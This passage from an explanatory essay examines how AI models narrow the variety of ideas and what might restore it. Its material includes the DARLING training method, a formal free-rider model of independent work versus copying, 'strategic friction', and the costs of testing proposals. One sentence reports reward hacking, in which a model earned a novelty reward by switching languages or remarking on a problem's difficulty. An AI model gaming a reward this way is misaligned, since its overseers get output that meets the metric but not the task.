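| Larger model, before | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Trained for quality alone | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Trained with DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Training with DARLING produced better and more varied answers than training for quality alone. Li and colleagues think the model learned more because it tried more kinds of answer. The only sign of lower quality was on a set of hard questions, where the smaller model won 31.1 per cent of comparisons when trained with DARLING and 33.9 per cent when trained without it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the judge was another language model, which may favour typical answers, as human raters do.

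The classifier also helps by comparing meanings rather than wording. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual strings of words instead, the smaller model gave 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 under DARLING. On mathematics, a model learned to earn this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. Most institutions cannot train the commercial models they use, so they depend on developers to adopt a method like this. A government or company that runs an open model could apply the method itself.

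### Effort before assistance

People can also add variety before the model starts. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o problems that students had identified, such as the difficulty of walking far in high heels, and asked for a different solution to each. The model's ideas were almost as varied as the students' own (0.739 against 0.773). But the students had written their ideas earlier, for a course, and none of them worked with the model. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people did write first drafts, but this saved them little time.

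People short of time will therefore tend to skip the first step, and a formal model helps to explain what happens when they do. Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production*, consider $n$ people who divide their time between working things out for themselves and using what others have worked out. Person $i$ spends a share $q_i$ on independent work, which pays $w$ per unit of time. Copying pays more when others do more independent work, at a rate $\theta$. The person's payoff is

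$$w q_i + (1-q_i)\,\theta \sum_{j \neq i} q_j.$$

With eleven engineers, $w = 1$ and $\theta = 0.4$, copying has a payoff of 4 if the other ten do only independent work. Working alone has a payoff of 1, so everyone wants to copy. As more of them copy, there is less independent work to copy and the payoff from copying falls. It reaches 1 when each engineer spends 25 per cent of the time on independent work (0.4 × 10 × 0.25 = 1), and the shift towards copying stops. Everyone then gets 1, the same as if copying were impossible, a paradox that Rogers identified in 1988. The engineers would each get 1.56 if they could all commit to spending 62.5 per cent of their time on independent work.

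Denrell and colleagues then add *absorptive capacity*: people can use others' knowledge only to the extent that they have done independent work themselves. In the simplest version, the payoff from copying is multiplied by $q_i$, so an engineer who does no independent work gets nothing from colleagues. In the example, each engineer now spends 68 per cent of the time on independent work, and the payoff rises to 1.27, so everyone is better off even though knowledge is harder to use.

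*Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by the same researchers (Liu, Denrell and colleagues, 2026), applies this to AI. They recommend "strategic friction", such as requiring staff to show evidence of independent effort before they use a model's output. They give a formal argument for the rule, but the argument is not a test of it. The mathematics concerns how much independent work people do, not whether they explore different options, so eleven engineers could all spend their 68 per cent on the same junction.

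A rule also differs from the friction in the formal model, where an engineer who has done no work gains nothing from copying, so nobody needs to enforce anything. People can often use a language model's answer without having thought about the question at all, and a hurried official can satisfy the rule with a token paragraph. In the formal model, copying also becomes less useful as soon as colleagues stop exploring. But a language model trained on the work of thousands of other institutions will go on giving good answers for years after one city's engineers stop exploring, so the city may not notice what it has lost. The argument for friction is therefore stronger for a whole profession than for a single office.

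### When a machine can test the proposals

Where software can test proposals, an institution can tolerate many bad ones. Li and colleagues' results on mathematics give an idea of the gain. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and averaged its results over four competitions. After ordinary training for correct answers, it solved 23.4 per cent of the problems on a single attempt and had a 53.4 per cent chance of getting at least one of 128 attempts right. With DARLING, the figures were 26.9 and 61.0 per cent. Variety added more percentage points with many attempts, as one would expect when a program can pick out the correct answer.

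AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system introduced in 2025, uses this principle to write programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The creativity researcher Alwin de Rooij sees such *evolutionary search* as a way for AI to find algorithms that people had not imagined, according to *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean serve as the evaluator, and in 2026 they verified AI-written proofs of new results. Because a checker tests only whether a proof is valid, a typical approach has no advantage over an unusual one.

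If each proposal has a probability $p$ of being good and a test costs $c$, the expected cost of finding a good one is

$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose one proposal in a thousand is good. If each test uses one cent of computer time, finding a good proposal costs $10 on average. If the proposals are traffic schemes and each trial costs $1 million, finding a good one costs $1 billion on average.

Policy trials can also give wrong results. Suppose 90 per cent of good schemes and 10 per cent of bad ones pass a trial. If a city tests a thousand unlikely schemes, only one of which is good, about a hundred will pass, and fewer than 1 per cent of those will be good. If one scheme in five is good, 69 per cent of those that pass will be good. A city with slow and unreliable tests is therefore right to try mostly plausible schemes, which are also the ones a language model tends to suggest.

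Companies can run a cheaper, partial test by surveying customers before they build anything, as Terwiesch and colleagues did, and a city can simulate its traffic. But a simulation can probably predict queues under a new signal plan much better than it can predict whether drivers will accept a charge or shops will staff a night delivery. Automatic testing might then speed up the department's work on signals more than its search for other options, and so strengthen the preference for quick feedback that March described.

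### Trials in working institutions

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies inside a working institution. The prompt comparisons used a model's output on invented product briefs, and their participants were students or online recruits. Li and colleagues used benchmarks, and the argument for friction is mathematical.

The closest real-world cases, Sturm's trading desk and the startups that received case studies, changed how people used AI but did not aim to restore lost variety. The trading desk case covered a few months and the startup case ten weeks, which is too short to show whether people keep working in a new way after the novelty fades, or whether an institution with more varied proposals goes on to try more varied things.

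A transport department could run a simple trial. Half its teams would write down their own schemes before using an AI model, and the other half would have no such rule. The department would count the distinct schemes on each group's longlists for two or three years. It would also need to record which schemes the city went on to try.
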